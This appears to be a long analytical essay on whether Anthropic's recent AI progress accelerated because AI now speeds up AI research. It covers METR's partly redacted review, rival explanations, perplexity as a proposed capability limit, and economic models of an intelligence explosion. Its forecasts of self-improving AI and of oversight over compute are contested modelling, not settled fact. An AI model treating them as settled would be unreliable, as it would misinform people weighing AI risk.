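METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi says the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on hidden evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

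That is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods behind the speed-up, but hiding them leaves outsiders unable to judge its cause. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes one researcher's answer from METR's report: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". This researcher, who works inside the company, evidently prefers an explanation other than AI, but the redaction prevents readers from learning what it is.

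Zvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR's staff saw both and most came to believe in a doubling. However, METR says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it would probably not settle the question even if Anthropic published it.

### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic's public risk report had described the same trend more cautiously, as a significant speed-up from AI but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa compares the two. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration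 of 1.97.

The public sentence described the central estimate accurately, but a reader could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the company's previous risk report, from February. It objected that Anthropic relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey and ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up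 research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that this was probably happening.

### One jump or a steeper line

The simplest alternative to faster improvement is that Anthropic built one unusually good model. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but was only one point above the trend. On this evidence alone, a one-time jump would be a better explanation than a faster rate of improvement.

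Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when Mythos was new, considered whether the model was a one-off jump. A single result can be a fluke. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic might have brought future progress forward by spending more on one training run, which it could not keep doing.

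The main evidence against a one-off jump comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. After such a jump, later models should improve at the old rate, but Anthropic's newer internal models kept improving at the faster rate. Zvi accepts that a single jump could still explain the results from the public models alone.

There may also have been both a jump and a change in the trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that this fitted quite well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later, to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a new model. These estimates are based on one person's lines through a few noisy points, but they suggest that a jump could account for about a third of the apparent acceleration, and probably not all of it.

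A jump in model size also seems to conflict with METR's finding about training compute. dprkay suggests they could both be true if Mythos used about as much compute as the long-run trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Compute would then still be growing at its long-run rate, even though Mythos was much larger than the models around it.

### A speed-up that OpenAI had already had

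The blogger nostalgebraist offers the strongest alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, since Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Anthropic's slope then doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even in the ordinary ECI, without internal models. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the first doubling, it could also have caused the second, with Anthropic adopting it later.

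This explanation requires no new cause, and it fits METR's worry that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its scores began rising faster. But Anthropic may not have scaled up that kind of training until later in the year.

METR partly accepts the argument, since it thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. This complicates its 80% estimate. If something else started the acceleration and AI now causes most of it, either the other factor must have faded as AI's contribution grew, or the trend line should have become steeper during the year. dprkay suspects that it did become steeper, with progress at about 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026 and at double that earlier pace only recently, but the error bars are too wide to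 tell.

OpenAI's scores followed a roughly straight line after 2024. If Anthropic's are following the same pattern, they should keep rising at the new slope, then flatten once reinforcement learning can't take a larger share of computing power. dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. If AI is instead the main cause of the speedup, the scores shouldn't flatten at that point, and may rise faster as the models improve.

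### Hiring and spending

Anthropic has also been spending more on nearly everything. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. But steady staff growth helped produce the old trend, so hiring can explain a faster pace only if it sped up or if new recruits were much better than earlier ones. Outsiders do not have the figures to check either possibility.

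METR's finding about compute covers training, not the compute used to run AI agents. METR would count the agents' contribution as caused by AI, which is right in the sense that the agents do the work. But if Anthropic sped up mainly by running many more agents, better models would explain only part of the speedup.

Spending on agents can't grow at its recent rate for long. In October, usage by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers reached $23,000 a day each at list prices. Three more doublings would bring that to $184,000. Even if the agents cost OpenAI only a tenth of the list price, as dprkay assumes, each of those researchers would use almost $7 million of computing power a year. Cheaper models could postpone the limit. Estimating whether the acceleration could continue without such growth in spending requires an economic model.

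### Training for the tests

AECI consists largely of tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. A company that concentrated on them could make its AECI score rise twice as fast while its models improved at the usual pace on everything else. The straight-line trend on WeirdML and the low success rates Naam found for real research tasks are small pieces of evidence for this.

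dprkay adds that the index may tend to form straight lines whatever the models do. People write new benchmarks in response to what current models fail at, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. A straight line could therefore hide a real acceleration as easily as training for the tests could create a false one.

Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, because models also made large gains on DiG-bench and BlenderWorld, which came out after the models they tested. The index can also miss progress in AI R&D, the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi suspects that Anthropic built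 Model 2 for internal research and left out some general skills. If companies do this more often, a general index will increasingly understate how much their best internal models can help with AI R&D.

### Algorithms, compute and Kaplan's figures

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

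This supports METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although both rely on Anthropic's data. It also weakens Todd's inference from the price of Mythos, since outsiders have evidently been bad at guessing how much compute Anthropic's models used.

Epoch AI separates algorithmic progress from growth in compute by calculating how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper on which ECI is based, estimates that this efficiency grew about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations achieve as much as 6 × 10²⁶ did with the previous year's methods. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 36-fold a year.

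Efficiency was growing quickly well before AI could do much research, so the importance of algorithms does not show that AI is improving them. But it does affect how to interpret METR's result. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, Anthropic is ahead of *AI 2027*. If they supply 80%, AI has to speed up algorithmic progress only about 1.9 times to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic level with the scenario.

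Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the rest of his account, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new algorithms, even if the final training run is fairly small.

### The dispute over perplexity

Four days before Kaplan's post, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The measurement uses the base model, before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of *p*, then

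log-perplexity = average of −log *p* over the whole text

Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Pachocki, who says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, a model at that level typically gives the correct token a probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, or a probability of about 50%.

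Such a small difference can matter because most tokens are easy to predict, and the remaining errors are mostly in the parts of a text that require knowledge or reasoning. But Zvi doubts that the improvement in perplexity alone caused the breakthroughs in mathematics. Nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, and one coincidence is weak evidence of what will happen at 0.7.

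Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement, sooner than Zvi had expected. Zvi had thought securities law might keep Anthropic silent until 14 December because of its recent stock-market listing. But Kaplan opposed using perplexity as the main measure, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

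OpenAI's figures support his first objection. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. The growth rate of ECI roughly doubled during those years, and most of the gain came from training after the base model was finished, so a regulator who tracked only perplexity would have missed it. This also supports Kaplan's point about incentives, because a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

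Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. A model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so it can have a worse score without being a worse model. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test text, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may need to switch to bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI may also have changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for the change, and it admits that its test text is short.

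Perplexity is still useful for explaining the acceleration because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and they improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The late arrival of reasoning training, which is nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, cannot explain these gains. Larger training runs could explain them, and so could better algorithms, whether people or AI found them. Separating the effects of compute and algorithms would require OpenAI to publish each base model's training compute alongside its perplexity.

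## Economic models of whether the loop speeds up or dies down

AI can make researchers several times as productive without making AI progress several times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project go ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast, which is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10). Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast.

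The 3.6 figure covers only labour. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and having faster staff doesn't give a company more chips. Better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments because they design them more carefully. But if they have to try most ideas on nearly full-sized models, they will spend much of the time they save waiting for results.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

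Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour by people and AI, both starting at 1. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, an assumption made for illustration. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same.

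| σ | Labour × 3.6 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.1 | 330 | No limit |

Apart from the top row, the results for 3.6 times the labour are all similar. A company could therefore get a substantial speed-up from AI and learn very little about whether a shortage of compute will stop it later. Progress can also accelerate a lot before a bottleneck takes hold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the value in the third row and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

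Nobody knows which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This implied a σ of 2.58, meaning labour and compute could easily replace each other. But nearly full-sized experiments also became more expensive as models grew, and when Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, σ was about zero. They had only 27 data points and no strong reason to prefer either estimate.

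If σ is 1, labour that is 3.6 times as productive makes research 1.9 times as fast. If better algorithms normally supply half of all AI progress and growth in compute supplies the rest, a tenfold gain on most of the work makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9).

### The growth equation and its threshold

That calculation takes the amount of AI help as given. In recursive self-improvement, better AI also provides more help, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. Most models of this contest use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation:

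d*A*/d*t* = δ *R*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms, so doubling it means getting the same ability from half the compute. *R* is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

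growth rate of *A* = δ *R*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed research staff, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. AI companies have avoided this by adding staff and computing power every year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If labour can replace experiments, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

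*r* = λ/β > 1

Roughly, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In both columns of the next table, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes six months. The difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in the middle column (β = 0.6) than in the last one (β = 1).

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if *r* = 1.33 | Months needed if *r* = 0.8 |
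|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 35 | 121 |

Ten doublings, which make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take three years above the threshold and ten years below it. Above the threshold, the equation then gives infinitely many more doublings within the following year. Real algorithms would reach some limit first, so the equation can't be used to predict what would happen that far out.

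If research also depends on experiments, the loop needs a higher return to speed up. With σ at 1 and equal weights, *R* grows only with the square root of *A*, so *r* must exceed 2. With σ below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

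The loop still matters below the threshold. If *r* is 0.5 and compute keeps growing, each improvement leads to another half its size, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement, which here is double. *Speed-up calculator*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, combines this effect with the faster growth in researchers that automation would bring. Davidson guessed that full automation below the threshold would make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. Progress would settle at that higher speed instead of continuing to accelerate.

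### Estimates on both sides of one

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that the loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. One estimate for computer vision is 1.2, but the true value could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.6.

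Tadepalli's own estimate of *r* is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and *r* is the logarithm of the first growth factor divided by the logarithm of the second, 0.92/0.86.

Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do at all. In Tadepalli's model, the loop therefore requires both that AI get cheaper to run quickly enough and that the share of research only people can do shrink quickly enough.

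Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how quickly that share is shrinking. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as a probability.

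Efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. But the finding that AI is learning new research tasks fast enough depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. The agents in the shadow evaluations struggled to choose what to pursue, and this may not get easier as time horizons grow. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the loop.

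### How much research one point of capability buys

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from how much AI helps today instead of assuming full automation. The group of nine economists, some of them at METR, published its model in July. The loop accelerates if

(efficiency gained from more research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from greater efficiency) > 1

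Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They set the first term at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the third term using ECI, on which past models gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

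The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, doubling algorithmic efficiency would add 4.5 points, those points would double research effort, and the extra effort would double efficiency again.

To see whether AI is that useful yet, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by less than half. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

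This conclusion could easily change. If the return to research is 1.89, as in the language-model estimate, instead of 1, the threshold drops to 8% a point and the loop meets it. If AI has only doubled the value of people's work, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, each point is worth about 4% and the loop falls far short. Even if the fourfold gain for staff is real, total research effort would rise by less, because research also needs compute. The calculation also combines a poll about one model with another model's score. Finally, 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones.

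Better data would help with most of this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how AI companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They call the effect of capability on research effort the hardest term to measure, because studies of uplift rarely compare one model with a slightly better one. Information on training compute has been scarce since 2024, and even the split between research and training compute is disputed. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies spent a third as much compute on research as on training, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to final training runs.

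In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They did not find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem rather like an epidemic. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The reproduction number is

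(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next model) / (rate at which research gets harder)

For example, suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive but uses up easy ideas, which makes further progress 5% harder. If 60% of the benefit reaches the next model after testing, review and training, the reproduction number is 6/5, or 1.2. If only 40% does, it is 0.8. Slow human review could therefore keep the number below 1 even if the AI were very good at research.

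Burtsev simulated AI progress with several strengths of feedback. The capability scale runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the model, an improvement takes six months to affect later research. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date based loosely on expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
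|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to forecast dates, and says there are no direct estimates of the feedback, of how much of it gets through, or of how fast research gets harder. The pattern is more useful than the dates, because it shows that in the model, feedback well below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, and narrowly crossing the threshold doesn't produce a sudden jump.

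In this model, higher spending speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore improve its AI systems quickly while the loop remained weak, or cross the threshold before anyone noticed progress accelerating.

Every simulated burst of self-amplification eventually fades, because the model assumes a fixed limit and research gets endlessly harder as AI approaches it. Burtsev accepts that a new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another burst. The model therefore shows how a loop could die down, but provides no evidence that the real one will.

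Measuring one company at a time could also miss a self-sustaining loop. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two companies, which is enough to sustain the loop even though neither company could sustain it alone.

### Davidson's three stages

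METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up about 1.9 times. A week later, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considered this strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI R&D, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He divided the loop into three stages, similar to the terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

He changed his mind most about how much research labour better AI provides. He now thinks this stage of the loop is much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.

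He changed his mind less about whether more labour produces more total research effort. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. As the table of elasticities shows, when σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort. Anthropic's algorithmic progress exceeded that limit if AI sped it up 2.4 times, but not if the lower estimate of 1.9 is right.

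Davidson's argument also assumes that compute for experiments hadn't started growing faster, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish that. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could slow progress later.

The remaining stage is how much capability a given amount of research produces. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had thought, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, especially through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this stage by more than he did, since something else must have made progress faster. However, progress may not stay this easy.

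Davidson thinks the loop could still either speed up or die down, and is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will automate much of the engineering and routine research behind new models. But he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential.

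One argument that the loop will die down is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert recalls that AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job. Cunningham and colleagues describe how automating narrow research could produce a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and the parts of training that AI can't improve then limit further gains.

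Even so, small, checkable improvements can greatly speed up research, and agents have moved well beyond tuning a single score since March. Lambert's objection is stronger against the claim that acceleration will last, because that may require new kinds of methods once the current ones stop producing gains.

He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can make good use of three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. The growth equation accounts for duplicated work through λ. If λ were 0.4, 10,000 times as much research effort would still make progress 40 times as fast. Estimates of *r* also include duplication among human researchers, so Lambert's point lowers them only if AI agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. They may well, since the agents' gains in METR's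 NanoGPT experiment levelled off much sooner than people's.

Finally, people will continue to decide who gets computing power, because companies won't give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone. Lambert doesn't consider this a large obstacle. It may become one if companies want to use agents for the most expensive experiments, but managers who see agents using computing power well will be tempted to give them more.

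METR's result doesn't refute Lambert, who expected 2026 to be a year of rapid progress. A doubling followed by steady improvement at the new pace would fit his prediction, but a second doubling driven by AI would be hard to reconcile with it.

### Data, chips and methods that need scale

A shortage of data could slow the loop even if AI were good at research. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, says much of what AI needs to learn exists only in experts' heads or would have to come from studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, collecting enough data would take months and learning how to use it would take longer. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, says a lack of human experts limits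 that work too.

Davidson replies that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so much more efficient learning is clearly possible. Reed answers that efficient learning can't help when the data doesn't exist. This problem seems more serious for chipmaking or medicine than for AI research, where companies can record their own researchers' work and computers can check many of the results. Data may therefore limit how far the gains spread more than it limits the loop itself.

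Compute is a harder constraint to avoid. Better AI brings in more revenue, which AI companies can spend on more chips, and this creates a second loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But it is likely to be slower than the software loop, because chips, power stations and data centres take time to build, and Americans' objections to data centres stopped at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

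Compute may also matter because some of the best algorithms work only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research by Gundlach and colleagues on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a tiny training run, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and in a run a hundred times larger, it was 28 times as efficient. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that become more effective as training runs grow.

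Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with companies' training compute growing as it did, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed fixed at a much smaller amount, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. If the language-model estimate of *r* shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 1.89 to about 1.0, which is the threshold.

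This is a serious problem for models that hold compute fixed and assume algorithms will keep improving at their historical rate. But Forethought points out that frontier models are now trained at a far larger scale, where AI may find methods that nobody could have used before. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do.
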